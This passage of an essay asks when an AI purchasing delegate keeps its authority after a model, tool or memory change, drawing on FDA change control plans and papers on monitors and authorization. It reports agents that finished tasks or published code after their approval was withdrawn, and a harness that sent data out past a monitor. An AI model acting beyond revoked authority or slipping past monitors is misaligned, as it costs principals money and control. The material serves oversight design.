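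The harness can also fail to preserve an agent's identity while the model stays the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that lost the identity instructions in their system prompt sometimes resumed work with replies that seemed appropriate, but identified themselves as the underlying model when asked ("I'm Claude, an AI assistant"). A principal who judged from the conversation alone could easily miss the change. The experiments compressed long schedules into a short time, so they did not test what happens over weeks.

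The last candidate is a persistent character. This comes closest to the reason in *Warner*, where the principal relied on the agent's skill and integrity. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) asks what people recognize in a reply that seems typical of Claude. He suggests that it may be a real pattern of dispositions, which would help people predict the system's responses to new situations, though nobody has yet run the tests that would confirm this. He distinguishes the character from whatever has it. A different model or a human parodist could have a recognizably Claude-like manner, and a single continuing system could lose its character after an update.

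The manufacturer didn't authorize every agent that negotiates like its delegate, so having the same character isn't enough to give an agent authority. A familiar manner may also be poor evidence of the qualities that matter in a purchase. A new version could write emails as courteous as the old one's and still give away $4,000 in the negotiation.

Loi also cites a proposal by Andrea Ferrario, who treats AI systems as artifacts whose identity depends on whether they remain equally trustworthy for their purpose. On its own, this seems to imply that two equally trustworthy purchasing services are the same system, even though the manufacturer authorized only one of them. The proposal works better as a test of whether a service should keep the authority it already has.

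Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) take a legal approach in *How to Count AIs*, distinguishing "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. The seller mostly needs thin identity, to know whose offer it is. The second position needs thick identity, because it requires a way to tell when one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this can be determined from a model, an instance or a thread, since several of these may share a goal or have conflicting ones.

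Their solution is a new type of company, the "algorithmic corporation", owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could own property and make contracts in its own name, and a digital certificate would prove which actions were the company's. The AI systems in charge would have a reason to vet their successors, because after a bad choice the company could lose the money and computing power they need for their own goals. No such companies exist yet, so that incentive is a prediction. If the manufacturer could appoint such a company, it would probably have no more say over a change of model inside it than over a change of staff at its accounting firm. The most developed legal proposal for giving AI agents a stable identity is therefore close to the first position.

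### Whether anyone chose the version

The obvious objection to the second position is that hardly anybody chooses a model version the way Martin & Franklin chose Esenwein, so a rule that protects a personal choice would usually serve little purpose.

Some people do choose, though. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users objected so strongly that the company restored it. According to Loi, they missed its warmth and conversational style as well as its abilities. He cites Huiqian Lai's study of 1,482 public posts about the episode, which separated practical dependence on the model from attachment to it and found substantial evidence of attachment. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) offers an explanation for robots and other AI systems with bodies. It proposes that a long-term user forms a picture of a particular agent from its physical presence,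 behavior and their shared history, so the user can feel that the agent has gone even though the system is still running.

These GPT-4o users wanted company, so their case is a poor guide to delegating a task like buying sensors. A better commercial example is an operator that tests several versions of a model, picks one and pins it. Substituting another version overrides that deliberate choice. But the operator chose the version for its results and would probably be happy with a successor that got the same prices, whereas many GPT-4o users did not want an equally capable replacement.

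The law on personal services gives the operator more protection than that. Under the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *Sally Beauty*, when someone delegates a personal service, courts don't ask whether the substitute is as skilled or trustworthy as the original. One good reason not to compare people is that comparisons are slow and unreliable. A client can't send the replacement accountant back to prepare the March figures and see if she does them as well. Model versions are easier to compare, at least until the provider retires the old one, because an operator can run both through the same 20 sensor negotiations and look at the prices.

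## Third position: authority survives changes approved in advance, as with medical AI

If an operator can run two model versions through the same 20 sensor negotiations, it can also agree with the manufacturer beforehand on what result would be good enough. The third position relies on such agreements. On day 1 the manufacturer approves a *change plan* that specifies which updates the operator may make, how it must test each one and when it needs new approval. If the update on day 8 follows the plan, the new version keeps the authority to bargain. Otherwise the delegate stops bargaining until the manufacturer approves the update.

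The manufacturer then doesn't have to accept every new version or approve each one individually. A purchasing manager who knows nothing about models can still decide whether he would accept one that pays $1 more per sensor than the one he tried.

The most developed system of this kind is for medical devices in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to AI software before the maker has built them.

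### Why the FDA approves changes in advance

Makers generally have to submit a device to the FDA again if they change it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is manageable for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but a company can retrain an AI model whenever it has enough new scans, and each retraining could require another submission. Most makers have avoided this by not updating the model. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for monitoring medical AI after sale, counts over 1,500 machine-learning devices authorized by the FDA by June 2026 and says they are generally locked after authorization.

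The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a device maker needs no new submission for a change consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already approved. The section covers every type of device, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, though most of the discussion has been about AI.

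Section 515C has two safeguards that would also suit a purchasing delegate. The FDA may approve a plan for changes only if the device is safe and effective without any of them, so a maker can't win approval for a weak product by promising to improve it later. And a company seeking clearance for a new device because it resembles an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each small change could become the baseline for the next.

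The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is non-binding guidance. The FDA's current version (August 2025) keeps the same three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must also state how often it expects to update, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every device will get the same ones. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another brand of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients.

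The modification protocol describes how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update for each change. The maker has to keep its test data separate from its training data and set the passing score in advance. It should compare a new version with both the original device and the most recent one. If the new version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

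In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how its tests address those risks. The maker must also consider the changes together, because two updates that are harmless separately may interfere with each other.

A plan can't change what the device is for. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker has a plan to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, and can release the retrained model if it does that and still catches enough real emergencies. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker can't advertise this improvement without a new submission, because the plan included no tests of prediction.

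A listed change also fails to qualify if the maker departs from the protocol, for instance by judging the new version against a different reference diagnosis. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too.

Doctors who use the device don't approve the updates, but the FDA recommends telling them that a plan exists and that updates may change how the device performs. After an update, the labeling should describe what changed and how well the device now works. The FDA also suggests that makers consider whether users can decline an update, how users will see which version produced a result, and whether the maker can go back to an earlier version.

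### An update to a lung-scan program

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from about 200 others. In 2024, the FDA authorized version 1, which uses only the scan, along with a plan for changing it. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it combines the two models' outputs.

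In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, including 83 with the disease. Version 2 had to detect the disease in more than 30% of the patients who had it and correctly rule it out in more than 80% of the others. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that the data had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more on either measure. IMVARIA had set that margin in the plan.

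| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients whom it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, although the intervals are consistent with it being no better than version 1, or very slightly worse. The 10-point margin is so generous that, with a large enough sample, a version that detected five fewer patients in every hundred could also pass. The protection a plan gives therefore depends heavily on the margin its author picks.

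The two versions disagreed about 10 patients. The published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about the other two. An update can pass and still be worse in a particular case, which matters to a manufacturer making only one purchase.

IMVARIA also kept version 1 in service. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300, Fibresolve uses version 1 alone. An operator can keep a delegate's old model in service only while the provider still offers it.

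### Few makers use plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Other counts give higher rates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) from 2024 alone. If both studies had counted the same way, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 combined, so they probably included different devices or looked for plans differently. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, Innolitics (2026), a consultancy that advises device makers, counted 86 authorizations between April and June 2026, of which 12 referred to a plan.

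Of the 43 plans in the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90% had a public list of modifications, but only 74% had a public explanation of how users would be told about them. Makers that explained this mostly relied on changes to labeling or instructions (70%), while 30% planned to write to users directly. A doctor who learned the software two years ago might not reread the instructions, just as a manufacturer might not reread an operator's terms.

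Dabek and colleagues could not identify what holds makers back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying for approval. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal for similar plans, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee future changes. The problem is worse for buyers of general-purpose models, because they don't decide what the next version will be.

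### Other ways to draw the line

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented are exempt. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail is needed, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, so a provider can't be sure whether "we will move to the next model" is enough. The Act became law in 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It probably doesn't class buying sensors as high-risk, so this rule too can only serve as a model.

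Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a rule for US government agencies that use AI to help decide matters such as claims for disability benefits. No agency has to follow it yet. When an agency makes a "material model change", it would have to update its public file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo would judge whether a change is material by four factors:

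- whether outcomes change, such as the share of claims the agency approves
- whether the system relies on different reasons
- whether some groups of people fare differently
- whether the basic design of the model is different

The FDA starts from a list of permitted changes, whereas three of Caputo's factors concern what a change does. Judging a change by its effects suits a rented model better, because the operator can't list the changes a provider will make to the weights. It can measure whether the average price rises from $46 to $48, whether the delegate has stopped using delivery dates as a bargaining point, or whether it now gets worse terms from small sellers than from large ones. But the operator learns these things only by testing the new version, so it can't tell the manufacturer on day 1 which updates will need approval.

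Caputo also compares the proposal with a requirement for agencies that make regulations. An agency may finalize a regulation that differs from its draft, but it must let people comment again if they could not have anticipated the difference. The manufacturer could apply the same standard to the delegate by asking whether it could reasonably have expected, on day 1, that its buyer would behave this way.

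### A change plan for the sensor delegate

A workable plan for the sensor purchase could combine the FDA's list of permitted changes with Caputo's focus on outcomes. In the version below, the effect ceiling stays the same however the model changes.

| Update | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| A newer snapshot from the same provider | Run the full test first, and switch only if the new version passes |
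| An urgent security repair | Install it at once, but make no new offers until the delegate passes the full test |
| A change to memory or compaction | Test first that the delegate still honors its open offers |
| Another provider's model, a new tool that can spend money, or different instructions on price | Get the manufacturer's approval |

The first three rows are the plan's *transition envelope*, which is the list, fixed when the manufacturer makes the grant, of changes to the delegate that the grant survives. The rest of the plan could read:

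1. Tests. The operator runs the day 1 version, the current version and the new version through the same 40 simulated negotiations. Twenty recreate the manufacturer's trial orders and 20 are new. Each simulated seller has a lowest acceptable price that the delegate can't see, and some of these prices are above $50. In 10 of the negotiations, the delegate's file contains an offer that is still open.
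2. Thresholds. The new version passes if it never tries to exceed a limit, honors every open offer, closes at least 90% of the deals that were possible at $50 or less, and pays on average no more than $1 a sensor above either earlier version.
3. Rollback. The operator keeps the previous snapshot available for as long as the provider serves it. It switches back within one working day if the new version tries to exceed a limit, denies an open offer, or agrees to pay more than $48 without a reason that a human reviewer accepts. If it can't switch back, the delegate completes purchases already agreed and stops bargaining.
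4. Notice. The operator tells the manufacturer two working days before a planned switch, and on the same day as a security repair. It names both versions and gives any test results, including failures. Neither an update nor a rollback changes an open offer.

With a $1 margin, a permitted update should cost the manufacturer no more than about $1,000 on the whole order. Comparing each version with the day 1 version keeps losses from adding up across updates. If the operator compared each version only with the one before, four updates that each raised the average price by $1 could take it from $46 to $50 without any of them failing. Whether 40 negotiations are enough to detect a $1 difference depends on how much prices vary from run to run.

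Under this plan, if a new version averages $46.90 in the simulations, against $46.20 for the original, the manufacturer hears about it on day 6 and it takes over on day 8. A version that always pays $50 fails, and the delegate stays on the old snapshot. This assumes the operator pinned a snapshot. If the delegate runs on an alias, it loses its authority to bargain when the alias switches and regains it only after the new version passes.

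The urgent-repair row is included because requiring approval could leave a flawed model running all weekend. Under it, the delegate can't open new negotiations for a few hours, but no one has to reach the purchasing manager on a Saturday.

### How well the medical analogy holds

IMVARIA decides when to retrain Fibresolve and on which patients, but the operator of the sensor delegate rents its model and usually learns little about how the provider trained the next one. The operator could write the parts of an FDA-style protocol about testing and releasing an update, but not the parts about training data and retraining methods. It could also say little in its description of modifications except that it will use whatever the provider releases next. The FDA would probably reject that. An approved plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks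 for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, and a typical update to a delegate looks a lot like that kind of replacement.

The sensor purchase may not need such a strict standard. The FDA asks for specific changes partly because a bad diagnosis can kill a patient. A manufacturer with a firm effect ceiling risks only a limited sum of money, so it can reasonably let the operator say little about how a new version came about, as long as the version's performance tests are demanding. Without a ceiling, the argument for copying the FDA's strictness is much stronger.

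The tests are also harder to design for a negotiation. Fibresolve gives one yes-or-no result per scan, and the scan stays the same whichever version analyzes it, so the researchers could reuse scans from past patients. In a negotiation, the seller's replies depend on the delegate's offers. If the old version offered $46 and the new one would have opened at $43, the record of the old negotiation doesn't include the seller's reply to $43. The operator therefore has to simulate sellers, and real ones may behave differently.

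The right answer is also harder to establish in a negotiation than in a diagnosis. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for 94.7% of the Fibresolve patients. No such evidence exists for a real negotiation, because the seller doesn't reveal the lowest price it would have taken, and the lowest price isn't always the best deal. A delegate that gets $44 by threatening a supplier the manufacturer will need next year has arguably done worse than one that pays $47. The simulated sellers in the sample plan have a known lowest price, but this makes the test precise only about price. The medical standard is imperfect too. Experts agree only moderately when they diagnose this disease from scans and clinical findings, and the FDA asks makers how they will handle errors in the reference diagnosis.

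Some of the manufacturer's requirements do have a right answer, though, such as honoring the open offer and ordering 1,000 sensors. The medical precedent applies well to these duties. It applies least well to bargaining skill, which was the main reason for using an AI delegate.

The FDA employs specialists to review plans and can take a maker to court for ignoring one. The sensor delegate's operator, however, would write its own plan, run its own tests and report the results to a purchasing manager who may not know whether 40 negotiations are enough for a test. A large customer could hire an outside tester, but a small customer would mostly have to trust the operator, though it would at least have a written promise about performance to enforce.

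A careful plan could easily cost more to write and test than the $4,000 at stake in the sensor purchase. An operator with 200 similar delegates could spread the cost by writing one plan for all of them, and a mandate that runs for years could justify its own plan. For a single 30-day purchase, it would usually be cheaper to pin a snapshot that the provider won't retire before day 30 and leave the harness unchanged.

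## A formal rule for when a grant survives a change

A change plan like the one for the sensor delegate works only if the operator follows it. If the operator switches models and forgets the test, the new version keeps bargaining and the manufacturer may never find out. Software could enforce part of the plan by blocking the delegate after any change the manufacturer had not allowed.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a rule for deciding when a grant remains valid after the agent that holds it, or its situation, has changed. They call this problem *authorization continuity*. Their rule needs a monitor, software outside the delegate that checks every action with outside consequences. For the sensor purchase, the monitor could be a gateway in the manufacturer's purchasing system that checks each offer and order before sending it. If it checked only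 orders, the delegate could promise $60 in an unchecked email.

### Three questions

Zhang and Zhang separate three questions that people often run together:

1. Has the agent or its task changed in a way that matters to this grant?
2. If the grant is still valid, how much authority should be active now?
3. What authority can no evidence from the agent's work ever exceed?

The manufacturer answers the third question on day 1 by fixing the effect ceiling, written B. B is a set of effects on the outside world, here every offer and order for this sensor at up to $50, until day 30. The monitor also keeps a running budget for the limit of 1,000 sensors, because two orders for 600 would each look acceptable alone but together exceed the limit. Only a new grant from the manufacturer can replace B.

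The second question concerns the active authority, P(t), which is the part of B that the delegate can use at time t. The manufacturer might start it at $48, the price above which the sample change plan required a reason that a human reviewer accepts. The software that runs the delegate can propose a different level at any time, and the monitor then computes

P(t) = proposed authority ∩ B

where ∩ means whatever the two sets have in common. A proposal to go down to $45 takes effect at once. A proposal to go up to $50 needs whatever evidence the grant specifies, which here is the reviewer's approval. A proposal to go up to $55 yields $50 at most, however good the evidence is.

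The transition envelope, the sample plan's list of permitted changes, answers the first question. The monitor labels each change it observes, and the grant remains active only while every label since day 1 is on the list. If a label is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the delegate's next action, even if that action would have been within B.

So before each action, the monitor checks that the grant is still in force, that the action falls within P(t) and that the budget has room for it. It can also check whether the action serves the principal's goal. This last check takes judgment, and a cautious version will sometimes block a useful action, but a mistake in it can't let the delegate exceed B.

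### Why no change can raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that everything the delegate does stays within a ceiling that a user issued, however often the delegate changes. They call this result non-amplification. It rests on four assumptions:

- Every effect that needs permission passes through the monitor.
- No action does more than the request that the monitor checked.
- All active authority, including any that the delegate passes to another agent, lies within a user-issued ceiling.
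- The delegate can't alter the monitor.

The proof is the chain of inclusions Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B. An action's effects lie within the request, the monitor admits only requests within P(t), and P(t) lies within B. Since no effect bypasses the monitor, every effect lies within B.

The proof depends on its assumptions, and the second is probably the easiest to break. In an example from the proof's appendix, the harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs a test that it has permission to run, and the output goes to a remote server. The monitor followed its rule correctly, but its information about the agent was out of date. The manufacturer would have a similar problem if an updated ordering tool turned every order into a monthly subscription. After the monitor approved a single order for $46,000, the manufacturer would owe that amount every month.

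Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem covers only single effects. The sensor delegate may read its own price limit and may write to sellers. Telling a seller that the limit is $50 therefore breaks neither permission, but it could easily cost the manufacturer $4,000.

Starting P(t) at a low level gives less security than it seems to. Suppose a run of good small orders raises the limit from $48 to $50. Someone who has taken control of the delegate can place good small orders too, so the only secure limit is still $50. A lower limit is secure only if raising it requires something the delegate can't produce, such as the reviewer's approval. Many schemes for "earned autonomy" expand an agent's authority as its record improves, and Zhang and Zhang accept this as long as the record can never change the ceiling.

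The proof does not depend on the transition envelope. The price limit in B and the running budget of 1,000 sensors together already cap the bill at $50,000, so suspending the grant on day 8 isn't needed for that. The envelope addresses the concern behind the second position, that the manufacturer may not want this successor acting for it at all. For instance, switching to another provider's model might leave every possible effect the same but put an agent in charge that the manufacturer never approved.

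### What counts as a change

The monitor needs to know which changes to look for. Zhang and Zhang give six classes, shown here with examples from the sensor purchase.

| Class | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The model, provider, instructions, harness or saved memory | The model update on day 8 and the compaction on day 10 |
| Capability | Tools, services or credentials | The delegate gains a tool that can pay invoices |
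| Delegation | Other agents that do part of the work | The delegate hands the search for sellers to a second agent |
| Task or phase | The stage that the work has reached | The delegate moves from comparing prices to placing an order |
| Trust context | Outside content that starts to guide later behavior | A line from a seller's data sheet ends up in the delegate's saved memory |
| Enforcement | The checks themselves | The operator turns off the price check or the log |

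The classes overlap. For example, a data sheet that ends up in memory changes both the trust context and the control state. Not every change calls for new approval, and the right response depends on the grant. The phase class is the easiest to miss because the delegate doesn't change. It has the same model and tools when it places the order as when it collected quotes, but a mistake now does much more harm. Changes to enforcement are the most serious because they can undermine the theorem's assumptions. They should need approval from someone with more authority than the delegate.

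Several familiar arrangements are special cases of the rule. When a delegate has full access for a whole session, the envelope includes every change and B has no limit, so the theorem holds but guarantees nothing. The first position is more careful because it keeps a ceiling. At the other extreme, exact-hash binding computes a fingerprint of the delegate's state and ends the grant if a single byte changes. If the fingerprint covers the delegate's memory, the grant ends as soon as the delegate saves the seller's first reply. A fingerprint of the weights alone would be closer to the second position's key-person clause.

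Per-action confirmation requires a new decision for every action, including the first one after any change. The drawback is approval fatigue, since the purchasing manager has to approve every message. A fourth arrangement ends the grant only when the list of tools changes, so the update on day 8 would not end it.

### The sensor purchase under two envelopes

Suppose the first envelope includes routine compaction and newer snapshots from the same provider that have passed the operator's test. On day 5 the delegate offers $46, which is within the active limit of $48. On day 8 the operator switches to a new snapshot that has passed, and the monitor finds the label for that change on the list. On day 10 compaction occurs, and the monitor finds its label there too. If the manufacturer had listed only model changes, the grant would have stopped on day 10. When the seller accepts on day 12, the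 delegate submits an order for 1,000 sensors at $46, and the monitor sends it. This uses up the budget, so the delegate can't order any more, although the grant runs until day 30.

The second envelope allows compaction but no change of model. On day 8 the monitor records the new snapshot and suspends the grant. On day 12 the delegate submits the same order at the same price, and the monitor blocks it. The manufacturer would have been happy to buy at $46, and it still can if someone reaches the purchasing manager and the manufacturer issues a new grant before the offer lapses on day 15. The rule does not address whether the seller can legally hold the manufacturer to the offer in the meantime.

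Switching back to the old snapshot on day 9 would not revive the grant, because the rule considers every change since day 1. The rule is therefore stricter than the sample change plan, which let the delegate resume bargaining once a new version passed. An operator can still allow this by using the active authority as well as the envelope. For an urgent security repair, the envelope would include the repair, and P(t) would immediately shrink to completing purchases the delegate has already agreed to. P(t) would expand again once the repaired version passed a test that the delegate can't run or grade itself.

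Zhang and Zhang have not tested the rule on any deployed agent. They propose a first study that would replay tasks while changing the agent and measure how often grants survive, how often an action exceeds its original limits, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to approve again. The last two rates matter most for the sensor case, because a rule that stops the delegate every few days would be worse than pinning a snapshot.

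They also leave the choice of B to the user, who faces the same trade-off as the manufacturer did between a $46 and a $50 limit. B also doesn't improve the delegate's bargaining below that limit. In the first run, a new version that always pays the active limit would buy at $48, costing the manufacturer an extra $2,000, and the monitor would approve the order. Only the operator's test could have kept that version out. The rule requires a passing result before the delegate can bargain, but a poor negotiator would still get through if the test were weak.

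Another problem arises if the old and new versions run at the same time. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two successors, each of which passes the envelope check. If both inherit the grant, they can spend 200 units in total. Similarly, if the switch on day 8 is slow, two versions of the sensor delegate could each buy 1,000 sensors, leaving the manufacturer with a bill of up to $100,000.

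Zhu and Wang would retire the old version and activate the new one in a single step, with one record of spending for both. Going back to an earlier version would therefore not restore its budget. If the delegate has already bought 600 sensors, the restored version can buy only the remaining 400. Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test runs, but these covered only 32 cases that they had written in advance.

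### When the evidence no longer applies

The envelope in the first run admitted the new snapshot because it had passed a test. But test results can go out of date even if no one made a mistake. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid, meaning authentic and unexpired, from evidence that still applies to the current system. An evaluation of version 17 of a harness remains a valid record after the harness is updated to version 18, but it may no longer support giving the agent any authority. The manufacturer's 20 trial orders are in the same position after day 8, because a different model placed them.

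Under Shajari's rule, software recalculates the agent's authority after each relevant change. It uses only the evidence that still applies, follows the principal's policy and never exceeds the principal's ceiling, so a model update doesn't have to end the grant. A trading agent whose model has been replaced might still analyze companies and recommend trades, but lose the power to place orders until someone has tested the new model. The sensor delegate could also keep collecting quotes on day 8 and regain the power to make offers when the new version passes its tests. If the evidence explicitly covers the new version from the start, the delegate could keep its full authority.

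This raises the problem of actions the agent started before the change. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an *authority epoch*, and attaches the current number to every approved action. In the main example, an agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and the epoch becomes 42. Software at the end of the queue rejects the order because it carries the old number, and the order needs fresh approval under the new limit. The number changes only when the authority does, so if the manufacturer's new model received exactly the same authority as the old one, an order already in the queue would go through.

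Shajari tested the design on an open-source trading project connected to a simulated broker. Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, though Shajari did not report the new limits. In another test, the simulated market moved outside the conditions the agent's evaluation covered. The software cut the maximum order size from $10,000 to $1,000 and suspended live trading, then restored both when the market returned to normal. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy allowed live trading to continue with a $5,000 limit, so somebody still has to decide how much authority a given amount of evidence justifies.

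In the test of epochs, the checking software rejected an old order before it reached the broker. The test gave the order directly to that software, so it involved no real queue or exchange. With an outside broker, the agent's authority could still change between the check and the broker's acceptance. The design also can't respond to a change that nobody observes. If a provider updates the model silently, the epoch stays at 41 and the old orders go through.

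### Checking authority when the order goes out

All of these designs check authority both when the principal grants it and when the agent acts. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci argues that the later check is the critical one. A person who learns that she has lost her authority stops working, but an agent may keep going because its credential is still valid, even after the job is done. Bucci calls this "ghost execution".

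In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested how often agents do this by giving five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still held. Partway through most runs, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the status. Santos-Grueiro also ran the tasks without any change of authority, and ran every version with and without a final check by the service, for a total of 16 experimental conditions and 1,440 runs.

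The table shows how often the agents completed the task without authority when the service made no final check.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

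Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused many of the requests on cybersecurity grounds.

The agents can't fairly be blamed for all of the first column, because in most of these cases they had no way to learn of the change. But in 14 of the 36 cases, their ordinary tools would have shown the change if they had looked again. GPT still completed 8 of those 14 without authority, and Sonnet completed 9. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12. Notices worked much better, except with Qwen, which often sent the final change together with an earlier step, before a notice could arrive.

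The approvals in this study lapsed for reasons other than a model update, and the tasks were artificial. Still, a suspended sensor delegate would be in the same situation. If the manufacturer suspends the grant on day 8 and the delegate doesn't hear about it, it will probably place the order unless something blocks the purchase.

A second experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix bugs and publish the results. The owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production. Without a check at the moment of publication, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests every time. With the check in place, all 12 unauthorized publications were blocked. In 11 of those runs, the agent then followed its instructions for losing production approval and published to a separate staging area. The sensor delegate might have a similar fallback, such as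 sending the draft order to the purchasing manager.

Some software gives the model no chance to check whether anything has changed. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, the standard approval step runs an action once a person approves it, without checking again. When Santos-Grueiro changed the facts before the action ran, all 28 attempts resulted in unauthorized changes. Seventeen security notices for three agent products describe related failures. In 5 of them, an approval survived a change such as a rewritten script, and in the other 12 the software did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, so the notices show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

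Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the service checks for a complete and current approval in the same step that makes the change permanent. A single approval has to satisfy every condition. Suppose the manufacturer approved revision 7 of the sensor, the seller replaced it with revision 8, and the manufacturer approved that too but later withdrew its second approval. A check that let different approvals satisfy different conditions could wrongly allow the purchase of revision 8, because the approval for revision 7 is still live and the withdrawn one matches the current revision.

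The check added less than a millisecond in most tests. A harder problem is that the approval and the order may be in different companies' systems. The manufacturer's system can issue a single-use permission that expires after, for example, ten seconds, but if the manufacturer withdraws its approval within those ten seconds, the seller's system could still accept an order.

### Updates that give a tool new powers

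Tools change too, and the person who approved a tool may not hear about it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes a schema for each tool, listing the arguments it accepts. A developer can add an optional argument without breaking old requests, but the new argument may let the agent do something the user never considered. For example, version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander let an agent run a command. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose which program would interpret the command, so a safety rule written for the usual interpreter might no longer work.

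*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) looked for such changes in 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Tool schemas changed 1,197 times. Every old request stayed valid in 580 of those changes, and 412 of the 580 also allowed the agent to send something new. Most of the additions were probably harmless, such as a limit on the number of search results. At least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the agent acts on, where it sends data or how an action runs. These were concentrated in a few servers, so they are a poor guide to how often a typical tool changes in this way.

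Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that scan such tools or connect agents to them. None of the six whose behavior they could determine prompted the user to reapprove a widened tool, and the documentation for the other two described no such check. The sensor delegate could have this problem if its ordering tool gained an optional field for the account that receives the payment. The manufacturer's monitor might approve an order based on its price and quantity and let $46,000 go to the wrong account.

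Under the proposed SchemaCaps rule, a tool keeps its approval only if its new schema doesn't let the agent send anything the old one didn't allow. If the software can't determine this, it prompts the user. Given the approval fatigue among coding users, it would be useful to know how often this happens.

| When the user has to approve an existing tool again | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| After any change, including to the tool's description | 2,004 |
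| After any change to the schema | 1,197 |
| When the SchemaCaps rule finds a possible widening | 645 |
| When the change breaks old requests | 617 |

The last rule lets all 412 widenings through. SchemaCaps catches them with only 28 more requests, partly because it doesn't ask about changes that only narrow what a tool accepts. The 645 requests average about 17 per server over 21 months, but they are unevenly spread because one server added file-path arguments to 37 tools. Ameur and colleagues did not test the rule on real users, and they acknowledge that this many requests could still lead people to approve without thinking.

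SchemaCaps can't detect a change in what a tool does if the schema stays the same. Any attempt to judge a model update from the outside has the same limitation. The new version on day 8 accepts the same messages and uses the same tools as the old one, so any difference in how it bargains will appear only in its behavior.

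## How much past updates have changed behavior

The more often updates change how a delegate bargains, the stronger the case for new approval or new tests. The manufacturer loses little by letting each version inherit the grant if new versions almost always bargain as well as the old ones.

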